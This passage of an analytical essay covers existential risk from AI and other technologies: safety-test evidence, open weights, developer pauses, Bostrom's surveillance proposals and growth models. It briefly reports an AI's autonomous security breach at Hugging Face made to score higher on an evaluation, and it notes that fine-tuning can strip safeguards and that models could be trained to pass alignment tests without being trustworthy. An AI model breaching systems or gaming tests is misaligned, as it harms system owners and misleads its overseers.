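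Passing a safety test is weak evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would probably pass too. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that 95 per cent of safe models and 60 per cent of dangerous ones would pass the tests. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to about 7 per cent.

METR's main reason for reassurance, that current models are not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, will also stop applying as models improve. A more capable successor will need a new safety case. Cosmic rays provided natural evidence that particle colliders were safe, but there is no comparable natural evidence for checking the safety of AI models.

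### Model weights that nobody can recall

Some decisions about AI are easier to reverse than others. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A company that keeps them on its own computers can withdraw the model or add safeguards after discovering a problem, although Nielsen doubts this would be simple. He compares it to shutting down Facebook or X, which would be hard because so many powerful interests depend on them. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the company cannot delete them all.

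Safeguards inside a published model are also easy to remove. Nielsen cites a finding by Kevin Esvelt's group that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Developers can try to avoid this by leaving dangerous material out of the original training. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The model performed very badly when asked for human viruses, but its makers warned that further training might get round this exclusion.

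Leaving material out of the training data may work less well for a skill such as hacking, much of which is ordinary programming and reasoning. Suppose a model's predecessor scored 30 per cent on a hacking test, and the new model would score 90 per cent if trained on everything but 80 per cent if trained without material on cyberattacks. Leaving that material out would cancel only a sixth of the improvement.

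Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but it isn't a trapdoor if the model is far from being able to end civilization. Defenders can also use a published model to find and fix weaknesses in software. The danger is in publishing much more capable models. If a company discovers after publication that people can use its model to make a recipe for ruin, it can't undo the publication, and everyone else has to rely on defences that may not exist.

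### Whether developers can slow down

If nobody can undo some of these decisions, making them more slowly would at least leave more time to find mistakes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation in November, including independent testing and a limit on using new models to build their successors.

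Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. This is a fair objection to treating superintelligence as a strict trapdoor. But he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it and believes that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

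Anthropic had meanwhile delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He considers six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

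The six-week delay probably did little to postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its research during the delay, so it could still improve the methods it would use when training began.

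Delays that affect research itself should achieve more. Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that how often a delay applies and whether it affects research matter more than the length of a single pause.

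Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Companies face a similar problem, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. They might all prefer everyone to slow down, but each gains an advantage by continuing while the others wait.

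Anthropic acknowledged this when it raised the idea of a global mechanism for slowing AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic said that all the leading companies would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays critics' charge that the company dropped its earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The training delay shows that a leading company can hold back briefly even when this puts it at some disadvantage, but it is little evidence that rivals could hold back together for years.

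### Whether safety work could make failure worse

Some philosophers argue that preventing early AI failures could be a mistake. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine someone climbing a rock face who is bound to fall off eventually. Chalk would improve her grip, but it would only let her climb higher before she fell, so a friend should refuse to give her any. They think AI safety may be like the chalk. If a serious failure is inevitable, and failures do more damage as AI becomes more powerful, then postponing the first one makes it worse.

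Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety techniques could improve faster than the danger grows, partly because every technique depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that preventing all harm takes great precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage at random. These are good reasons to think AI will never be perfectly safe. But a small risk in each new generation of AI makes failure inevitable only if the generations continue indefinitely and the risk does not keep shrinking.

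The argument also depends on what people do after the first failure. Suppose there will be 15 more generations of AI, after which people will know how to make it safe. A failure in any of the first ten generations would kill many people but leave humanity able to recover, while a failure in any of the last five would be an existential catastrophe. The table gives the chance of existential catastrophe for different levels of safety.

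| Chance of failure in each generation | If people stop for good after the first failure | If people always carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 67% |
| 10% | 14% | 41% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 2% | 8% | 10% |
| 1% | 4% | 5% |

If people stop for good after the first failure, modest safety work can do harm. Halving each generation's chance of failure from 20 to 10 per cent doubles the chance of existential catastrophe, because an early disaster is less likely to stop development in time. Larger safety improvements eventually reduce the danger, and existential catastrophe is less likely at a 1 per cent failure rate than at 20 per cent. The argument would be much stronger if the generations never ended. The chance that the first failure was existential would then be 11 per cent if each generation had a 20 per cent risk of failure, and 60 per cent if that risk were 5 per cent.

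If people always continue developing AI after a failure, every improvement in safety helps. The climbing example leaves out this possibility because the climber falls only once. Cappelen and colleagues count any event that kills at least 10,000 people as a failure, but a disaster of that size would not necessarily end AI development.

Real developers seem to fall somewhere between the two columns. In 2026 the AI company Hugging Face suffered a security breach in what Axios describes as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The pause did not end AI development, so it would be reckless to leave systems unsafe in the hope that an early disaster would make everyone stop.

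The argument is more useful as a caution against safety work that hides problems. If a company trains a model to pass its alignment tests without making it more trustworthy, the company loses the warning that a failed test would have given while the model was still weak. Publishing minor failures preserves some of that warning without letting them grow into disasters. Slowing capability growth also avoids the problem, because it gives people more time at each level of capability without postponing the first failure until models are more powerful.

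## Whether institutions could make a dangerous discovery survivable

A trapdoor is conditional rather than strict if a change in institutions could still prevent the catastrophe. Rival AI companies find it hard to slow down together, and some discoveries would require far more cooperation than that. Bostrom considers four routes to stabilisation, whose value depends on the danger: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals so well that almost no attempt succeeds, and governing the world so well that states keep vital agreements.

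| Route | Mass destruction becomes easy (Type-1) | Powerful states gain by striking (Type-2a) | Billions each do slight harm (Type-2b) | Careful people cause an accident (Type-0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict technology | Helps if people see the danger early | Helps if rivals also hold back | Helps if people see the danger early | Helps if someone suspects the experiment |
| Change motives | Little help once many people have the weapon | Useful, as only a few governments matter | Helps in a narrow range of cases | No help, since nobody means harm |
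| Preventive policing | The main remedy | Little help, and may make wars worse | Seldom needed | Little help |
| Global governance | Needed if some states refuse to police | The main remedy | The main remedy | Helps only if the authority judges the risk correctly |

Bostrom thinks a general halt to research is unrealistic, but giving up particular lines of research can be sensible. His example is laser isotope separation, which could make uranium enrichment cheaper and possible in smaller plants. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate for removing an obstacle to building bombs. Restriction is easier when production depends on a single supplier. Nielsen mentions ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict its sales to China. Copying those machines might take well over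 a decade. A weapon made of glass, metal and a battery would not depend on a single supplier.

Some dangers require both policing within countries and global governance. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone. A global authority would have to compel it to monitor them. Policing alone could make rivalry between states more dangerous, because governments have used strong control at home to raise taxes, conscript soldiers and spread war propaganda.

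### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with the "High-tech Panopticon", named after a design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, which Bostrom gave the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI analyses the video and sound as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines check that the officers don't abuse the system.

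He writes that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Covering 8.2 billion people would cost $1.15 trillion a year, just under 1 per cent of 2025 world GDP, which was about $117 trillion. At 2019 prices and market exchange rates, the share would have been nearer 1.2 per cent.

The sum is roughly right, but Bostrom offers $140 as a price the system might fall to and doesn't break it down. If each wearer set off one false alarm a week, and an officer spent ten minutes on each, that would take nearly nine hours of officers' time a year per wearer. The full $140 would then pay the officers about $16 an hour and leave nothing for equipment. The system is affordable only if false alarms are much rarer, although Bostrom expects it to save money elsewhere by nearly eliminating many crimes.

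Reliability is a harder problem than cost. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,200 people worldwide, each attempted one attack to devastate civilization. If devastating civilization took 1,200 successful attacks, stopping seven attempts in eight would be enough. If one success could kill everyone, police would have to miss no more than about one attempt in 78,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. Policing is therefore much more promising against easily made bombs than against the worst imaginable pathogen.

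### Why the system might have to come first

A government that tried to avoid these drawbacks by waiting until a real danger appeared might act too late, because the tags, the software and the political support would take years to put in place. Bostrom's case of the laboratory result and the blogger illustrates this risk.

International agreements may be slower still. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Governments need time to understand a proposal, negotiate it and put it into effect, and one may change its mind while another is being persuaded. The catastrophe could even come before they start if people deny the danger, or if experts can't explain it without revealing how to make the weapon. Bostrom acknowledges that the treaty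 to protect the ozone layer is a more encouraging precedent.

He suggests a compromise in which governments build the surveillance system early but leave it mostly unused. He admits that this creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes a warning that such a system would be difficult to dismantle and too tempting for a panicking or malicious government. Governments could guard against misuse by requiring several independent bodies to approve each use and by showing each official only the information needed for a decision. But a movement that took control of the state might also take control of all those bodies.

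The timing argument is a strong case against relying on improvisation. It doesn't settle whether to build the system early, because people would live with the risk of tyranny for years before any weapon existed, and for nothing if the weapon turned out to be impossible.

### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He thinks this reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether the reasons in favour outweigh those against, though many readers take him to be calling for the Panopticon. He says little about the drawbacks because he considers them well known.

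He suggests starting with partial measures in fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, these include tracking key materials, checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff and protecting whistleblowers. A few closely monitored companies could also make DNA to order, which would replace the open sale of DNA-synthesis machines.

Bostrom's one firm claim is that a *general* ability to cope with easy mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. This is nearly true by definition, because a technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability only if it would devastate civilization by default. Critics reply that vaccines, protective equipment or stronger buildings might do instead, but the definition already assumes that such defences are missing or too weak. The useful disagreement is about whether any Type-1 technology exists, and how long people would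 have to wait for a defence.

### Whether the protection could be the catastrophe

A world government able to stop every dangerous act could also stop every attempt to replace it. Critics argue that even well-meaning rulers would have to suppress dissent to keep the system running, and would be tempted to block harmless inventions that might shift power to other groups. Bostrom himself warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it "could be game over for political progress".

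Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance this century of an existential catastrophe that surveillance could address, and surveillance would remove four fifths of that risk, or four percentage points. If the system also added more than a 4 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, it would increase the total danger. The case for surveillance is even weaker if humanity could recover from the disaster but not from the tyranny.

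Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a cruder one begun in a panic. He also says the argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes. The first reply is reasonable, but the limit in the second is hard to put into practice, because a camera that records someone assembling a bomb will also record someone organising a strike.

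Other scholars have had a similar dispute over "existential security", the name Nathan Sears gave in 2020 to a proposed security framework for humanity's survival. Hobson and Corry asked in the title of a 2023 article whether it meant "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". Ćirković thinks they misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures, he argues, would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. That defence depends on who measures the threat, because a government that gains power from an emergency has a reason to exaggerate it.

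### Whether states are the greater danger

States may also be a greater danger than lone attackers. They built every nuclear weapon, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty banning biological weapons, while the Aum Shinrikyo cult's biological attacks failed. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and adds that safety laws usually exempt them.

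Bostrom proposes global governance, because states build dangerous weapons in large part out of rivalry with each other. A global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and then send in inspectors, or it could keep its own arsenal in case anyone cheated. Critics object that a world government would then hold the most dangerous weapons and have strong reasons to develop more. Ending wars between states would also not end civil wars.

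Bostrom also considers rulers who turn on their own people. Mass killing usually harms a ruler today because it provokes revolt and wrecks the economy, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints. He thinks the motive would usually weaken too, since such a ruler could keep power and wealth without killing anyone. That is only partly reassuring, because people's safety would then depend on what the ruler wants.

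A government may also have the power to solve a problem and not use it. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution to a dangerous first-strike weapon "becomes trivial", because the authority would forbid its use. But national governments have the power to end wasteful farm and fossil-fuel subsidies, and they often keep them because organised groups benefit. If governments captured in this way don't count as "effective", the hard part is creating one that does, and Bostrom offers no plan for that.

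### Fragility

Some dangers involve no attacker for the police to catch. Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, suggests that a certain type of complexity makes civilization fragile and that this may be inevitable. As *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* puts the idea, if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the systems people rely on will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Manheim regards this as one way for the world to be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, even though no single invention causes it.

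A worldwide protective system could add to the problem. The Panopticon would rely on electricity, data networks and chip factories. If it needed ten such systems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing badly in a given year, it would fail about once a century on average. When the cameras stopped working, the weapon would be as easy to make as ever, and people who had relied on the cameras might have no other protection.

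Backups would help if they didn't share the weaknesses of the systems they replace. A world of separate states isn't necessarily sturdier, because the states' trade and finance are closely connected. Collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could not rebuild, so fragility alone doesn't make a discovery a trapdoor.

### Changing the order of inventions

Even without surveillance or world government, people can try to influence which inventions come first. Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which could help even if every possible technology eventually arrives. Suppose a weapon carries a 2 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe until people have a defence. If the defence comes 20 years after the weapon, the total risk is 33 per cent. Delaying the weapon by five years and bringing the defence forward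 by five would reduce it to 18 per cent.

Individual scientists can affect when a dangerous discovery is made. They sometimes say that if they don't make it, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that their work would be a waste of time and money if it made no difference to the date, and that if it does make a difference, even a month could matter.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines, and says the reverse order could have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas. He also suggests that if space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, some people might have been living away from Earth by the time nuclear war was possible.

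Sandberg emphasises speeding up protective technologies more than bans, which tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and widely wanted. Protective technologies can make a dangerous one safer, defend against it or replace it. Solar power, for instance, can replace fossil fuels, and the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of total shipments. Ten doublings at that rate would cut the price by nearly 90 per cent. One willing funder can also be enough to support a protective technology. If 20 funders each had an independent 10 per cent chance of supporting a useful defence, the chance that at least one did would be 88 per cent.

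It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to develop a stealth bomber. Nielsen points out that a missile shield sounds defensive but could make its owner more willing to strike first, since retaliation would do less damage.

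Opinions about which technologies are protective also change. In 2002 Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could speed up defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call this protective work, although he is coming to think that using superintelligence for defence may be essential. Bostrom's 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies also included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default. He therefore wants independent evaluators to keep reassessing what counts as protective. This is sensible, but a funder can still do harm for years before anyone notices the mistake.

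### Defensive acceleration

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin 2023) argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead in the right direction. Buterin wants to speed up defensive technology without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this programme d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

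He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Widespread air filtering already slows the virus, pocket testers detect it in the air, and modern medical facilities can soon make a vaccine from open-source instructions. About 60 per cent of people put on masks when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak ends within two months.

Buterin uses the freedom tag as his example of safety through central control, and objects that the central authority is often the source of the risk. He also thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, he contrasts island powers, which tended to value freedom and trade, with the Mongolian steppes, where the choice was to "conquer or be conquered". This is a broad generalisation about history, but it gives a reason to expect defensive technology to protect political freedom as well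 as lives.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that dangerous AI may arrive in a few years, long before the defences are ready. He proposes legal liability for the harm AI does, and suggests extending it to the owners of any equipment an AI hijacks. This would give many organisations a reason to secure their computers and laboratories.

If Buterin were convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would cover all the chips at once, so nobody could exempt a favoured company. The design is clever, but it is a form of global governance, so Buterin's decentralised programme would still need central control in the worst case.

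*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* points out that d/acc relies on people continuing to build protective technologies, and to admire those who do, perhaps into the 2200s. Incentives might erode that culture. Nielsen's goal is a society that strongly prioritises protective technology while keeping its liberal values, but he hasn't worked out how strong that priority should be.

### Mapping technologies and reducing the number of attackers

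Ćirković wants researchers to start by mapping possible technologies before anyone makes the dangerous discovery. The map would resemble the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show which inventions lead to which others. He compares the mapmaker to a car mechanic, who knows what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail, but doesn't know every part in detail. Researchers could combine patent analysis, expert surveys and other forecasting methods, while explicitly allowing for uncertainty.

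The comparison to a mechanic is generous, because a mechanic has already seen many cars break down. A good map of the threats would also be dangerous. Bostrom notes that assessing risks can create new ones by spreading harmful information, and a list of the most destructive possible inventions would be very useful to someone who wanted to destroy civilization. A map also can't make people avoid the dangers it shows. Ćirković says that people could then suppress the main threats "one way or another", which leaves the problem of enforcement unsolved.

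Ćirković's other proposal is to shrink the apocalyptic residual of would-be destroyers by opposing totalitarianism. He thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of the residual. He calls this reasoning the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

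If he is right, intrusive surveillance could create some of the attackers it is supposed to catch. A system that stopped nine attempts in ten would not reduce the number of successful attacks if it made ten times as many people try. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and both Aum Shinrikyo and Anders Breivik came from democracies. Totalitarianism's effect on the number of would-be mass murderers is uncertain, and there are better reasons to oppose totalitarianism.

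### When no defence is possible

Bostrom concedes that differential technological development doesn't by itself solve the problem of a weapon that always has the advantage over defence. If such a weapon had a 2 per cent chance of ending civilization each year, civilization would last a median of about 34 years after the weapon arrived. Delaying its arrival by ten years would give people ten more years, which is worth having, but wouldn't change that median.

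Defensive acceleration would do little in this case because there would be few defenses to develop. It could still make the weapon harder to obtain, for example by securing laboratories, but that would not help if people could make it from household materials. Shrinking the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, would help if the weapon required many attackers. Otherwise, it would help only if their number fell almost to zero. A map of dangerous discoveries might save civilization by showing people what to avoid, but only if everyone who read it chose not to pursue them.

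Policing and global governance could in principle prevent catastrophe even with this kind of trapdoor, but temporary emergency powers would not be enough. People would be choosing between a permanent risk of destruction and institutions they could never safely dismantle, so the danger of lasting tyranny matters most in this case.

Ćirković mentions settling space as another way out. People could test risky technologies far from Earth, and a disaster on one world would not necessarily reach the others. Humanity could then survive a pathogen or an easily made bomb, though the people on the planet it struck would not. Settling space would not help against vacuum decay, which would eventually reach nearby settlements too. Ćirković also does not expect large-scale settlement soon.

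## Whether the danger passes, and what that does to the value of prevention

A weapon that nobody can defend against endangers people for as long as it exists, but the danger from a risky experiment may be over if the first run goes well. Anyone who wants to slow research down needs to know which kind of danger humanity mostly faces.

Suppose ten dangerous discoveries remain, and each has a 2 per cent chance of destroying humanity when someone makes it. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent. Suppose instead that new discoveries are harmless, but existing technology carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year for a century. The chance of surviving is 0.998^100, which is also about 82 per cent. If everything took twice as long, the chance of survival in the first case would not change, because people would still make the same ten discoveries. In the second case it would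 fall to 67 per cent, because people would live with the existing technology for two centuries.

According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Bostrom calls the risk that comes with each advance "step risk", and Ord calls it "transition risk". Risk that builds up over time is "state risk". A strict trapdoor is a step risk because nothing people do after the discovery makes any difference. A conditional trapdoor creates a state risk because the dangerous knowledge remains and institutions have to keep working year after year.

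Delay can still reduce step risk if people use the time to make the next step safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models this for an AI company, starting from a worked example by the AI Futures Project in which developing AI at full speed for 18 months carries a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control. Gan's scenario has a ceiling on monthly risk, and without protection the final model's risk would be 57 times that ceiling. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, the risk would halve every 2.9 months and fall below the ceiling after about 17 months.

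Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the 2.9-month figure is only a guess fitted to the forecasters' judgements. If each halving took twice as long, reaching the ceiling would take about 34 months. Gan allows only 30 months for all development, because a rival might catch up after that.

### Growth and existential risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually improves humanity's long-term chances. Their simplest model contains only state risk. If δ(A) is the yearly risk at technology level A, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is

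S = e^(−∫ δ(A) dt).

The integral adds up the risk over all future time. If the total is finite, faster progress reduces it, because people spend less time at each dangerous level. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of progress cannot change that. Stopping progress doesn't help either, since the yearly risk would stay above zero forever.

This model gives no reason to expect risk to fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can pay for safety. Society could consume an amount A but consumes only a fraction x of it and gives up the rest to reduce risk. The yearly risk is

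δ = δ̄ A^α x^β, where β > α > 0 and β > 1.

Better technology raises the risk, and sacrificing consumption lowers it. The planner chooses how much consumption to sacrifice at each moment to maximise expected welfare, giving less weight to the future. While people are poor, they sacrifice nothing and the risk rises. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they spend more on safety and the risk starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar theory about pollution.

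The risk falls fast enough to allow permanent survival only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, is greater than 1. In an illustration where γ is 1.5 and the risk today is 0.1 per cent a year, the risk rises for about 25 years and then declines, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would add about 0.7 percentage points to that chance.

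After its peak, the yearly risk declines slowly, eventually halving only about every 170 years under the paper's formula. The total risk over the 25 years before the peak is about 3 per cent, so most of the danger comes afterwards, while people are already making sacrifices for safety.

A strict trapdoor violates the assumption that β is greater than α. That assumption means people can always reduce the risk by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if people can't do this, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which would itself destroy civilization. In the original version of the paper, Aschenbrenner also warned that averting an eventual catastrophe "may be impossible" if a larger economy greatly raises the risk and research soon yields less.

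The speed of progress still affects how much time people have before reaching a trapdoor. If a strict trapdoor lay a fixed number of discoveries ahead, halving the rate of discovery would double that time. Avoiding that discovery would be far better, but changing the overall speed of progress doesn't do that.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider step risk, as in Bostrom's urn. If two discoveries are equally dangerous whether people make them together or one after the other, speed makes no difference unless policy responds to it. With a good policy response, faster progress can still reduce the total risk, because some safety measures, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, cover every experiment under way at the time. Others, such as protective equipment, are needed in each laboratory. If all the risk came from new discoveries, stopping completely would be safest. In the abstract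 of a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that once any risky technology exists, the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

These results depend heavily on sensible policy, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. In one of their examples, protective measures improve at a fixed pace whatever happens to the rest of technology, and faster growth reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. Each country would also like others to pay for safety, and Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people become. The model gives good reason to expect richer societies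 to care more about safety, but doesn't show that they will act together in time.

### How much risk is worth taking for growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In his first model, using AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a probability δ of extinction each year. People should keep using it until

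v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. This is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 by economists' usual estimates and average consumption is about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, so a gamble that is worth taking today may not be worth taking later.

Suppose AI brings growth (g) of 10 per cent a year and a yearly extinction risk (δ) of 1 per cent, so that g/δ is 10. If γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is only 5, and they shouldn't use AI at all.

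In his second model, people face the whole risk at once when they adopt AI. With γ at 2, they should accept up to a 4.9 per cent chance of extinction for growth of 10 per cent a year, and only 7.1 per cent even for infinite consumption, because there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make them. But if AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they should accept up to 29 per cent for the same growth, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

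Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering only people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Both arguments are weaker if slower, safer research would also eventually extend lives. Jones himself says it may be best to wait while safety work can still reduce the risk.

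If AI were certain to be a strict trapdoor, no benefit could justify building it. If it only might be one, the probability that it is replaces the one-off risk in Jones's second model. With γ at 2, anyone who put that probability above about 5 per cent should turn down AI that offered only faster growth. The calculation suits strict trapdoors because it leaves out anything people could do afterwards to prevent the catastrophe. With a conditional trapdoor, people could also spend money on institutions and defences, rather than only accept or refuse the technology.

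### What preventing one catastrophe is worth

Many philosophers think that preventing an existential catastrophe is astronomically valuable, because so many people could live in the future. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this is hard to combine with the belief that the risk is very high. He uses a model developed by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century has a value v if humanity survives it, each carries a risk of extinction r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

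V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and almost a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction X, from r to (1 − X)r, but can't change the risk in later centuries. Their chance of surviving this century rises by Xr. If they survive it, this century and everything after it have an expected value of v/r. The cut is therefore worth

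Xr × v/r = Xv.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. When r is high, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity then lasts for a shorter time on average. If r is 0.2 and X is 0.1, the chance of surviving this century rises from 80 to 82 per cent. Surviving it is worth 5v, so the expected value of the future rises from 4v to 4.1v. If r were 0.002, a cut of one tenth would also add 0.1v.

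The same argument applies to trapdoors if v is the value of the time between one dangerous discovery and the next. If such discoveries keep coming for ever, and each has a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity, the expected value of the future is 49v. Making the next discovery completely safe raises this only to 50v, because all the later trapdoors remain.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v. If the value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, with no growth in value, is worth about 0.56v. In all these versions a higher r makes the cut less valuable, so people who argue for prevention by emphasising how great the danger is may be weakening their case.

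Even 0.1v is a large value, equal to ten years of existence for all of humanity. Thorstad accepts that some prevention might be worth its cost for the people alive today. According to the Australian Treasury's published lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), later work by Jones justifies spending more than 8 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the existential risk from AI. This is his baseline result, which gives no weight to future generations. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reply to claims that prevention has astronomical value, but it gives little reason to neglect prevention.

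### The time of perils

Prevention is worth much more if the danger is temporary. The time of perils hypothesis, which people often credit to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Suppose the risk is r per century for N centuries and s per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction X is then worth

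Xv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + Xr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The left term is the benefit during the dangerous period, which can never exceed Xv. The right term is the benefit from a better chance of reaching safety, which can be enormous. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when r is 20 per cent.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
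|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v |

The dangerous period therefore has to be short, and the world afterwards extremely safe. If a strict trapdoor were certain to end humanity after N centuries, only the term on the left would remain. Preventing other catastrophes would then be worth less than in the constant-risk model.

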